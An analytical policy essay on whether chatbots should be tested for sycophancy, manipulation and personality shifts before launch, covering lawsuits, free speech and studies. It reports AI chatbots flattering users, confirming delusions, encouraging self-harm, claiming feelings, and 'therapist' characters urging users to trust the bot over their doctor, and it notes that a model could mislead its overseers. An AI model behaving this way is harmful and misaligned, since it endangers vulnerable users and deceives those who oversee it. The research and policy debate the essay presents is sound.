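It is much less certain that a model that flatters customers will also flatter its overseers. A company can make a chatbot gush by using a system prompt that its own researchers never use, so testing the consumer product may reveal little about how the model behaves in the laboratory. The company can also train away obvious praise but leave the model slanting its answers to please experts. A bad result on a sycophancy test would therefore be a reason to investigate further, but a good result would be poor evidence that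 the model is honest with its supervisors.

Testing just before a consumer launch is also too late, because a model can mislead its overseers inside the company long before then. The argument is a good reason for METR and Apollo Research to add sycophancy to what they already examine, but a much weaker reason for a rule that applies when ChatGPT gets a new version.

MacAskill and Davidson (2026) make the broadest claim for the importance of character in *The importance of AI character*. They expect AI systems to advise political leaders, draft legislation and run whole organisations, so small differences in honesty or willingness to push back will add up across hundreds of millions of interactions. In one of their scenarios, a head of state asks her AI chief of staff to plan the seizure of part of an allied country. A sycophantic system calls the plan brave and starts work, while a better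 one first raises major problems with it. They also argue that some kinds of character would make AI less likely to seize power. Their only empirical support for this is second-hand, from alignment researchers who told them that good character training helped models generalise in more aligned ways.

They take seriously the objection that competition and users' instructions will leave companies little choice over character. They answer that a handful of companies will probably dominate, that users rarely switch products over a mild annoyance, and that markets exert no pressure on how a model behaves in a rare crisis. This answer complicates the argument from incentives, because if a company can make its chatbot less flattering at little cost, competition does not force it to flatter, and something milder than a legal ban might persuade it to change.

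MacAskill and Davidson want it to be verifiable that a company's AI follows its published specification, but they stop short of asking for outside testing and explicitly set near-term harms aside. Supporters of testing before a consumer launch can cite them for the claim that an AI's character has large effects on society, but must make the case for a launch rule themselves.

### From guaranteed access to a power to block

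The mildest proposals need no new law. In *What Kind of Person Is Your AI?*, the law firm Baker Botts advises businesses to get a "character reference" from AI vendors by asking whether a third party has evaluated the model and whether the results are public. A teenager with a free account can't insist on an answer the way a bank choosing a system for its call centre can.

Companies can also make promises to the government, as six did when they signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Under the accord, the United States continues to rely on self-regulation, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model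 safety'*). Character Technologies, Replika, Chai AI and Nomi AI did not sign, so the accord leaves out companion apps, where emotional dependence is an obvious concern.

Guaranteed access for researchers would go a step further. It assumes only that outsiders would find something worth knowing and that some companies would otherwise shut them out or punish them for publishing. But researchers can already test a chatbot on the day it comes out. Transluce, for example, simulated more than 50,000 conversations to see how leading models respond to suicidal or delusional users, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). To justify access before release, supporters also have to show that many people would be exposed before a problem was fixed and that the fix would come too late for some of them. Access also wouldn't require anyone to do the testing, so academics might study ChatGPT in depth and never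 look at a small companion app.

Mandatory testing with published results would close that gap. Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators could require "predeployment behavioral audits" using measures like theirs. The case for mandatory testing depends more on the argument about incentives, because companies that gained from candour would publish without a rule. If warning people that a chatbot flatters them does not protect them from its influence, a published sycophancy score probably won't either, unless somebody else acts on it.

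Suppose an outside evaluator finds that the current version of a chatbot endorses delusional beliefs in 4% of trials and the new version does so in 12%. Few users would read the report, but journalists, business customers or an attorney general might. Under the legal theory in the December letter, a company must warn users of risks and avoid selling defective products. A company that launched the new version anyway would struggle to claim later that it had not known about the risk. Publishing the results could therefore have a substantial effect even without a pass mark, provided that someone is willing to enforce existing law.

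A power to block release is much harder to justify. Exposure must be large, users must be unable to protect themselves, companies must be unwilling to fix the fault, and the harm must be lasting. The test must also predict real harm well enough to justify a pass mark, and that harm must outweigh what people lose while they wait for a better model. Neither the attorneys general, the former officials at Georgetown Law, nor Cheng and colleagues ask for this power. The closest proposal is the recall that the attorneys general and the former officials want, but it would apply only once the product is in use.

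Blocking a release is easiest to defend when the new version encourages self-harm or confirms psychotic delusions much more often than the one it replaces. A delay of a few days would inconvenience most users only slightly, and releasing such a version could lead to someone's death. Blocking is hardest to defend when the new version is only blunter or chattier, because people attached to the old manner would benefit more from advance notice and the option to keep the old version for a while.

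## The case against a pre-launch requirement

The objections to a pre-launch requirement are about who would do the testing, when they would do it, and whose idea of good behaviour they would apply. Hardly anyone defends chatbots that flatter or manipulate people.

### Keeping scarce testers on catastrophic risks

Few organisations can test an advanced AI model rigorously and securely, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Its guidance on third-party assessments deals with severe harms, such as help with biological weapons. The Forum thinks outside assessors are particularly useful when a model nears or crosses a threshold for a capability that could cause such harm. It does not argue against outside testing of a chatbot's character. No one seems to have published that argument in full, so the version below is a rough reconstruction.

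Outside evaluators are scarce, and time they spend testing how a chatbot comforts lonely people is lost to testing whether it can help someone make a pathogen. If a flattering chatbot is released, the company can restore the old version, users can leave, and a court can order compensation. But if a model helps someone start a pandemic, nobody can recall the pathogen and no company could pay for the damage. The threat of a lawsuit is also a weaker deterrent at that scale. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so a disaster costing ten times its assets deters it no more than one that would just bankrupt it. Evaluators should therefore concentrate on harms that cannot be remedied after release, where testing beforehand does the most good.

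OpenAI holds part of this view. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) treats the safety of the most advanced models as a matter of national security and public safety, and wants Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate them. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. But the June agenda also supports regular risk assessments and independent audits of how companies protect teenagers, including from manipulative chatbots, and proposes nothing comparable for adults. A shortage of qualified staff alone cannot justify this difference, since auditing a chatbot for 17-year-olds takes much the same staff and skills as auditing it for 19-year-olds.

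The shortage also matters less than it seems, because testing a chatbot's character and testing it for cyber or biological risks mostly require different people. The Forum itself wants a cybersecurity specialist for cyber risks and a biologist for biological ones, and Constantin reports that OpenAI expects its assessors to divide up safety cases by expertise. Judging how a chatbot answers a manic teenager requires a psychiatrist, who wouldn't be testing for biological risks anyway. Both kinds of testing do need the same evaluation designers and the same company staff to arrange outsiders' access. The shortage is therefore a good reason not to give character testing to METR's small team, but it hardly justifies stopping anyone else from doing it.

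The supply of testers can also grow. OpenAI is backing two California bills that could help, one on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors. But a rule that took effect next month would depend on the testers who exist now.

A death linked to a chatbot is also irreversible, but supporters of the scarcity argument can answer that a pandemic would kill far more people. That justifies assigning most testers to catastrophic risks, though not necessarily all of them.

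### Relying on companies and the courts

If outside evaluators don't test for everyday harms, much of the pressure on companies to be careful has to come from lawsuits. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts, and say that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequately testing the effects of its "sycophantic design". *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that by July OpenAI faced about two dozen suits over such harms, and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Florida's attorney general has also sued, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*,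 thinks the state's complaint probably gives other plaintiffs a model to follow.

One advantage of lawsuits over testing is that a jury does not need a general definition of sycophancy, because it hears what one chatbot told one person and what happened next. A company that expects to face dozens of juries also has a strong reason to test its own product properly.

But litigation could last for years, and the company may have replaced the model several times before a verdict. Courts also mostly hear cases about deaths and breakdowns. The man with the food truck would struggle to find a lawyer, let alone prove that he would have kept his redundancy pay if the chatbot had asked about permits. If thousands of people lose money this way, the company may never pay for any of it.

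Liability can make chatbots worse, too. The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University warns that developers who face broad liability will restrict what their models can say, starting with some of the information users find most useful. A company that cannot predict what a jury will punish might have its chatbot answer every mention of grief with a helpline number. With a published test, the company would at least know beforehand what counts as a failure. Relying on the courts instead of a regulator would therefore not obviously restrict companies less.

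### Testing after release instead

More moderate critics accept that outsiders should check a chatbot's character but want them to do it after release. Their best argument is that testing is more independent then, because anyone with an account can test the chatbot and report what it did, whereas evaluators who test it before launch work on the company's terms.

A tester with a week and no real users also cannot detect slow harms such as dependence. Once a problem is found, a chatbot company can change its product for everyone overnight, whereas a carmaker has to bring every faulty car back to a garage.

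This argument is also partly a reconstruction. Two investigations by consumer groups show what outsiders can find without permission, but the groups behind one of them also want safety testing before launch.

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) tested how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI respond to troubled teenagers. Researchers at the children's advocacy group and psychiatrists at Stanford ran the tests, using teen accounts where the company offered them. Their scenarios covered 13 mental health conditions, including depression, eating disorders, mania and psychosis. In some tests they sent a single explicit message, and in others they let the symptoms emerge gradually over a long conversation.

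The chatbots often handled the explicit messages well but did much worse in long conversations. They missed signs of illness, got distracted by side issues and kept offering general advice when the teenager urgently needed professional help. Common Sense Media rated the risk unacceptable and recommended that teenagers not use chatbots for emotional support. It also worked quickly, testing ChatGPT under OpenAI's behaviour rules of 27 October 2025 and publishing its findings by mid-November.

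Hengesbach and Winters (2026), in *No license required*, investigated Character.AI, a companion app with more than 20 million monthly users. They work for two consumer organisations, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America. They had open-ended conversations with five of the app's most-used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters, one with each, playing a user with doubts about antidepressants.

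The characters at first discouraged harmful steps such as stopping the medication abruptly. Two later supported tapering off it under the chatbot's supervision and supplied personalised plans, and one of the two encouraged the user to follow its advice over the doctor's. One character told the user, "You know your own mind better than anyone with a clipboard ever could." All five claimed that the conversation was confidential, although Character.AI collects users' chats and may share user data with third parties. The app's safeguards can therefore fail when a user keeps talking, though five conversations are too few to establish how common such answers are.

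The Character.AI investigation also provides the best reason for checking after release, because it shows two gaps that a pre-launch requirement would leave. Users create many of the app's characters, so a "therapist" that hands out taper plans may not have existed when the company launched the underlying model. A test of the model alone would also have missed the emails that the app sends to draw people back into a conversation.

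Neither investigation, however, supports the claim that harm shows up only in real use. The testers invented troubled users and played them in long conversations. With early access, they could have done the same before launch. Common Sense Media also did not measure long-term effects on teenagers' mental health. So these checks mostly miss the slow harms that are supposed to justify waiting until after release to test. Finding those harms requires following users for months or studying the company's usage records, which nobody can do from an ordinary account.

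Incident reporting could fill some of that gap. Suppose a psychiatrist sees three patients in a month whose delusions grew during long conversations with the same chatbot. If she could report these cases to a central body, its staff might connect them with other cases and with a recent update to the chatbot. OpenAI describes reporting serious safety incidents as a core element of the laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois. But those laws aim mainly at catastrophic risks, and reporting of everyday harms is much less developed. Incident reporting would also work badly for flattery, because people who enjoy a sycophantic chatbot often consider it objective and see nothing to report.

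Pressure on companies after release probably gets results. Common Sense Media found that they had significantly improved their chatbots' responses to explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, which had attracted most of the publicity. But the chatbots still failed to recognise warning signs of other common conditions, and the improvement came after families had begun suing over suicides.

Evaluators can reasonably wait until after release to test for dependence, which no short test can observe, and to test characters that users build themselves. There is much less reason to wait when a scripted conversation would reveal a fault in an afternoon, because a company that skips that test leaves its users to find the fault.

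### Telling warmth from flattery

Any test of character needs someone to decide what good character is, which can be awkward. Common Sense Media's testers gave chatbots credit for validating a teenager's distress but criticised them for validating whatever teenagers said. Both judgments are reasonable, because a chatbot can accept that a girl feels hated by everyone at school without agreeing that everyone hates her. But graders would have to make that distinction across thousands of replies, and sensible graders would often disagree. The groups of raters that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied tended to differ when a user's moral claim was mistaken.

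Users also want different things. One widow wants comfort, while another wants help with the probate forms and no sympathy from a machine. If a test rewards one manner, companies will train their chatbots towards it, and the chatbots will suit people who prefer the other less well. Companies could offer a choice of personalities, as long as testers did not mark one of them down.

Some failures are not a matter of taste, such as a chatbot telling patients to trust its medication taper plan over their doctor, or dropping a correct fact because the user objects. Testers could score only cases like these and, for everything else, report how a new version differs from the old one without calling either better. That would help people who care about a personality shift, but it would let through a lot of everyday flattery, where graders cannot agree whether the praise was deserved.

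### Official standards and free speech

If the government sets the standard, the problem becomes political. Suppose a regulator counts a chatbot as sycophantic for agreeing with a user that the president's new tariff is a mistake. A company that needs approval for its next model then has a reason to train the model to defend the tariff.

*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) is the closest thing in print to a free-speech case against character testing. Barthold argues that the First Amendment to the US constitution protects AI output because people have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and companies have a right to editorial control. He thinks editorial control covers the choice of training data, the objectives a company sets when aligning a model, and the guardrails it adds. On this reading, a chatbot's manner is an editorial decision, much like a newspaper's tone. Barthold was not writing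 about sycophancy tests, but his argument would apply to any rule on how warm or deferential a company's model may be.

Civil liberties groups share some of this concern. The digital rights group EFF warns that without constitutional protection for chatbot output, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) raises the same fear about control over what information AI systems may provide, and adds that private litigants could use the courts to force developers to remove views they dislike. At a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026) panel in September, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center called government control over viewpoints probably the largest First Amendment danger in this area. But she rejected both the view that everything a chatbot produces is speech and the view that none of it is.

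American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide after using Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed and rejected the company's free-speech defence "at least for now", according to The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025). Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* reports that the judge agreed the company could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's output but declined to hold at that stage that the output was protected speech.

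The judge also let claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward, treating the app as a product for those claims without holding that it was one. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that the parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court has reviewed the ruling. The First Amendment issue has also come up in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. The widow of a man killed there argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

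Rulings on similar laws suggest how courts might treat a pre-launch requirement. The closest match is an Arkansas law that barred social media platforms from using design features that could lead users to addiction, eating disorders or suicide. A federal judge blocked it in December 2025, finding that its provisions "clearly impose content-based restrictions on speech" (MediaPost's *Arkansas Social Media Law Likely Violates First Amendment, Judge Rules*). A ban on releasing chatbots that encourage dependence would be rather similar to the Arkansas law.

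Requiring companies to disclose information is also legally risky. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025) describes a law that required social media companies to tell minors about the health effects of using their platforms. A federal judge found that it probably violated the First Amendment. That ruling makes the attorneys general's proposal for a permanent warning on every chat screen harder to defend. But in 2026 another judge refused to suspend a California law that requires AI companies to publish a summary of their training data, although xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had objected on free-speech grounds (The American Bazaar). US courts are generally more lenient when a state requires companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts. A sycophancy score might qualify if it measured how often a model endorsed false statements, but probably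 not if it rated the model's personality.

Two other disputes are still open. xAI sued Colorado in April 2026, arguing among other things that the state's AI law would force it to change how it trains its chatbot, Grok, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A rule that made companies retrain flattering models would invite the same complaint. xAI is also fighting Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. A federal judge declined to suspend that ban in September, but an appeals court paused it in October (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)). Because the one-sentence order gave no reasons and the case concerns images rather than conversation, it is weak evidence of how courts would treat character testing.

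In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected speech. In a follow-up, *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, he argues that courts and regulators still have meaningful tools. The key question, in his view, is what a regulation seeks to do and how enforcing it would affect speech.

Requiring a company to let outsiders test a model is the easiest rule to defend on free-speech grounds, because it restricts nothing the chatbot may say. Outsiders can then publish the results, which avoids forcing the company to criticise its own product. A power to block a model's release because officials dislike its manner is much harder to defend. If chatbot output is speech, such a power would resemble prior restraint, in which the government forbids speech before anyone has heard it, and American courts rarely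 allow that. Limiting the power to models that encourage self-harm would improve its chances in court, but a company could still challenge it. The First Amendment does not bind governments outside the United States, but officials anywhere could favour chatbots that agree with them.

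## How much harm sycophancy, manipulation and personality changes do

A single conversation with a flattering chatbot can measurably change how people judge their own behaviour. Whether chatbots do lasting harm is much less certain. The worst outcomes, such as psychosis and suicide, are too rare to show up in an experiment with a thousand people, so researchers know about them mostly from case histories and companies' counts of users in crisis.

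### Advice that takes the user's side

Before their experiments on people, Cheng and colleagues measured how often chatbots side with the user. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 11,587 prompts. These were everyday requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, and statements describing harmful or dishonest acts. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did (50% in the 2025 preprint). These figures are apparently percentage points, since people endorsed the action in 39% of the everyday requests and the models' average was 48 points higher.

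That makes flattery sound more common than it is. Cheng and colleagues counted only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user had done, and the typical model gave such a reply to fewer than a third of the everyday questions. The models' endorsement rate for the harmful statements was 47%, but most replies took no clear side, so the models endorsed roughly one in ten of the statements. The Reddit result is stronger evidence of flattery. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

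They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read one reply. The third was the 800-person live chat about real conflicts. On a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right, people who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) higher. Their willingness to apologise or make amends was half a point (10%) lower. The effects were one and a half to three times as large for imagined quarrels. Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. Half of those who had received flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

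A warmer, more human style of reply did not change these effects, which suggests that a company could remove most of the harm and keep its chatbot friendly. Telling people that the reply came from a human did not change them either.

The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved of the user with one that disapproved, so part of the gap may come from the critical chatbot making people doubt themselves. They also measured people's intentions straight after the conversation and didn't check later who had apologised. A half-point difference is a small harm to one person and may fade within days, but it could also lead some people to stop speaking to a relative.

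### Hardening political opinions

Sycophancy can also shift opinions on public questions. *What Research Says About "AI Sycophancy"* (Iyer, 2025) describes three experiments by Steve Rathje and colleagues in which people discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot. Some participants used a chatbot instructed to validate their beliefs, others used one instructed to challenge them, and others used one without special instructions.

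The validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These shifts are small, roughly the difference between rating your support for gun control at 70 out of 100 and at 73, and they followed a brief conversation. Daily use for a year might have a larger effect, or people might stop noticing the chatbot's praise.

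Rathje and colleagues also tried to find out which part of the flattery made people more extreme. The validating chatbot made people more extreme than the challenging one when both supplied facts, but not when neither did, so the effect seems to come from hearing one side's evidence rather than from praise. This is close to the border between persuasion and manipulation, because users can weigh the facts they are given but not the ones the chatbot leaves out.

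The model without special instructions had no significant effect on how extreme people's attitudes were. That is reassuring about the version tested, but a company can make a model flattering by accident, as OpenAI did in April 2025. The experiments also covered only one narrow kind of influence. They provide little evidence about false deadlines, guilt or other pressure tactics, where the likely harm is a bad purchase or decision rather than a slightly firmer opinion.

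### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Dependence develops more slowly than a change of opinion, so researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a 28-day trial (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and 981 people completed the study. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

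Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did the amount of time people spent with others. The study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes.

People who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, socialised less and became more dependent on it, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk. A man whose marriage breaks down in the second week may well talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier, without one causing the other. Dependence was also low to begin with, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

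The trial randomised the chatbot's character. For the same amount of use, people with either voice reported less loneliness and less dependence than people who typed. Among heavy users, however, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more compulsive use than text was, so a colder chatbot is not reliably safer.

Adjusting for time spent may hide some harm, however. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If a livelier personality does harm by keeping people talking, comparing people who talked for equally long removes that effect. Dropouts may also have biased the results. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) report in the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, that 2,539 people joined the trial, so more than 60% did not finish. Those who left may have been the people who found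 ChatGPT dull or upsetting.

Phang and colleagues also used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Among about 6,000 heavy users of its voice mode, most rarely or never showed signs of problems such as loneliness or dependence. In the top tenth the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. If harm is concentrated in the same way, an average across all users will not show it. If a chatbot badly hurt one person in 1,000 and left the rest unaffected, a trial of 981 people would probably show no effect.

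### Conversations that turned delusional

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, examined the chat histories of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came through a support group, and journalists referred some of the others. The logs contain 391,562 messages. Moore and colleagues defined 28 categories of behaviour and had a language model label every message. On a sample, the model's labels matched human labels 78% of the time.

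About half of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. All of the users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. The chatbots claimed or implied feelings or consciousness in 21% of their messages and attached grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5%. More than 70% of chatbot messages counted as sycophantic, but that category includes summarising what the user said, which good listeners also do.

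The replies to people in crisis are more worrying. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and the chatbot discouraged violence in only 17% of these cases. Moore and colleagues give two different figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% and 33%.

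These logs cannot show how common such spirals are, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had been through one and left out logs without signs of delusion. The logs also cannot show whether the chatbots caused them. Someone entering a manic episode may talk to a chatbot at three in the morning because he is already ill. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest, but a user falling in love with a chatbot would keep talking anyway.

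The logs show that chatbots sometimes respond to delusions in ways that a psychiatrist would consider dangerous, over thousands of messages with real users. Clinicians have begun to see similar cases. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Most of the Stanford conversations were with GPT-4o. Newer models do better when given the same histories, but *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found that the behaviour persists in every one tested.

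### Counting users in crisis

Only the companies can see enough conversations to estimate how many users are at risk. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The share is 0.15% for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and also 0.15% for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.07% of 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people. Each of the other shares would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI does not seem to have published new figures in 2026.

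OpenAI itself warns that estimates of rare conditions are easily skewed. Suppose 500 people in a million are in crisis. A detector that finds 450 of them but wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the rest will flag about 950 people, more than half of them by mistake. It will also miss anyone who hides their distress.

Even a perfect count would measure how many people in crisis use ChatGPT, not how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Troubled people may use chatbots more than others do. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had used it for help with their mental health, as had almost half of those in severe distress.

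Anthropic has come closer to measuring harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, using Claude to rate them. It found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. In 0.048%, it found signs that a distortion had happened. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written, because the words did not feel like their own.

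Sharma and colleagues think the true rate of harm is probably higher, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice seldom come back to tell it. However, the figure for severe cases could be well above the true one if Claude rated even a few moderate cases as severe. The researchers reported that more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, which allows for such errors.

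The overall rate also depends on what people use the product for. About 40% of the conversations were about software, and fewer than 1% of those carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the share was about 8%. Companion apps have few software conversations to lower their average, so Claude's overall rate would be a poor guide to the risk on Replika or Character.AI. These figures also count conversations rather than people, and one person in a delusional spiral can have hundreds.

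Companies could learn more by comparing users who happened to get different versions of a model. In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), former consumer-protection officials asked whether companies had run A/B tests comparing sycophantic with non-sycophantic behaviour, and what the tests had shown about growth and retention. Such tests could also track signs of crisis or dependence. If a company has run them, the results would be better evidence than anything outside researchers can collect.

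### When GPT-4o disappeared

The best-known personality change happened in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described losing a friend. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

The protests show that some people cared a great deal, but not how many suffered or for how long. People who were indifferent, or who preferred GPT-5, had little reason to post about it. A November 2024 survey by Phang and colleagues provides a little more evidence. They asked ChatGPT users about their reactions to changes in its voice or personality and received 4,076 replies. Both heavy users of voice mode and a random sample of other voice users appeared sensitive to such changes, and the heavy users reported slightly more distress. But respondents chose whether to answer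 a pop-up, and the survey took place nine months before GPT-4o was removed.

For a few people, the fear of losing a chatbot becomes part of an illness. Several of the users Moore and colleagues studied devised rituals and coded messages to preserve "their" chatbot between sessions. One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he talked of killing its staff. An update could be dangerous for someone in that state, but so could keeping the old model, since most of the delusional conversations took place with GPT-4o.

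This makes personality shifts the least well measured of the character harms. A company could fill much of the gap cheaply by surveying users when it replaces a model in stages. It could ask both those who have been switched and those who have not how they are sleeping and whom they have seen that week. Comparing the two groups' answers would give a fair estimate of how the change affected people, and repeating the questions after two months would show whether they had recovered.

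### What users gain

Chatbots also help people, so a rule that made them less helpful would do harm too. Moore and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. Their symptoms fell significantly compared with those of people on a waiting list. The trial is good evidence for a chatbot designed as therapy but weaker evidence for ChatGPT, and almost any decent help might beat a waiting list. In the survey by Phang and colleagues, users also said ChatGPT helped them cope with difficult situations.

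Someone who cannot afford a therapist may have nobody to turn to except a flawed chatbot. If a strict test pushed companies towards stock helpline replies, some of these people would lose real support, and no count of chatbot harms would include them.

Legislators have had to act on limited evidence. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a commission that studies technology for Virginia's legislature, found little scientific evidence that chatbots' design causes emotional harm across the general population. It found documented cases of such harm among both adults and minors, but limited evidence on how minors use chatbots. It still recommended legislation because some users have suffered extreme harm, companies have not done enough voluntarily, and the public cannot get better evidence without access to information that companies hold. The commission based the last reason partly on experience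 with social media, where a lack of public data delayed action for years.

This is a strong argument for making companies disclose what they know, but a weaker one for holding back a product, because uncertainty about the size of a harm is mainly a reason to measure it. Still, JCOTS is right that waiting also has a downside, and proof of the rarest harms might never come.

### How much harm would justify a rule

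Suppose a new version of ChatGPT gave a harmful reply to 12% of users who show signs of psychosis or mania, up from 4% with the old version. With 560,000 such users a week, about 45,000 more people would get a harmful reply each week. If one in a thousand of them came to serious harm as a result, that would be about 45 people a week. If OpenAI withdrew the version after four days, as it did with the sycophantic update of April 2025, about 25 people would be seriously harmed. If nobody noticed the problem for three months, the number would approach 600.

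Only the 560,000 comes from data, and it is a count of possible signs, not diagnoses. Still, the example suggests that very few of ChatGPT's users need to be at risk for a pre-launch test to be worthwhile, provided the test works and the delay is short. An app with 100,000 users and the same rates would have about one serious case every three years, which would hardly justify the same rule. A companion app of that size might justify it if a much larger share of its users were vulnerable.

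No trial could confirm an effect this small. Forty-five people among 800 million is about one in 18 million, while about 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania in any given week anyway. Insisting on population-level proof before requiring a test would therefore rule out the requirement. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and multiply an invented risk by 800 million to get an alarming number. A sensible middle course is to use the rate of harmful replies as a proxy for harm when clinicians agree that the replies are dangerous and real cases, like those in the Stanford logs, show people acting on them. Replies that confirm delusions or encourage self-harm meet that standard.

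The evidence on everyday flattery justifies measuring sycophancy and publishing the results, but not yet delaying a model that is better in other ways. Flattery affects far more people, but the measured effect is a half-point drop in willingness to apologise, straight after a conversation. The case for delay would be much stronger if people who used a flattering version for six months lost more money or more friends than people who used a blunter one. For personality changes, delay would be justified if there were evidence that many of the users attached to a chatbot are still worse off weeks after it changes, and not just angry on the day.

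## Whether tests before launch can detect these harms

Before launch, testers can only study how a model replies, because they have no real users to follow. They can still catch many of the replies that worry clinicians and measure how much a new version's manner differs from the old one's. But a test that lasts a few days cannot show whether people grow dependent on a chatbot over months, and even a large test can miss a failure that occurs in one conversation in ten thousand.

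### How a simulated conversation works

Most testers replace the user with a second language model, called a simulated user. This lets them run thousands of long conversations without exposing anyone in a crisis to a model that might make the crisis worse.

The tester starts by writing a profile of the user. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 profiles for a test called SIM-VAIL. They combined five psychological vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a person might want from a chatbot, such as confirmation of a belief or permission to do something risky. One profile describes someone in a manic state who wants approval for a reckless plan.

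The profile matters because the same reply can help one person and harm another. If a man asks whether he has washed his hands enough after handling raw chicken, "yes, you're fine" is a good answer. But if he has obsessive-compulsive disorder and has already asked six times, the same answer brings brief relief and makes him more likely to ask again.

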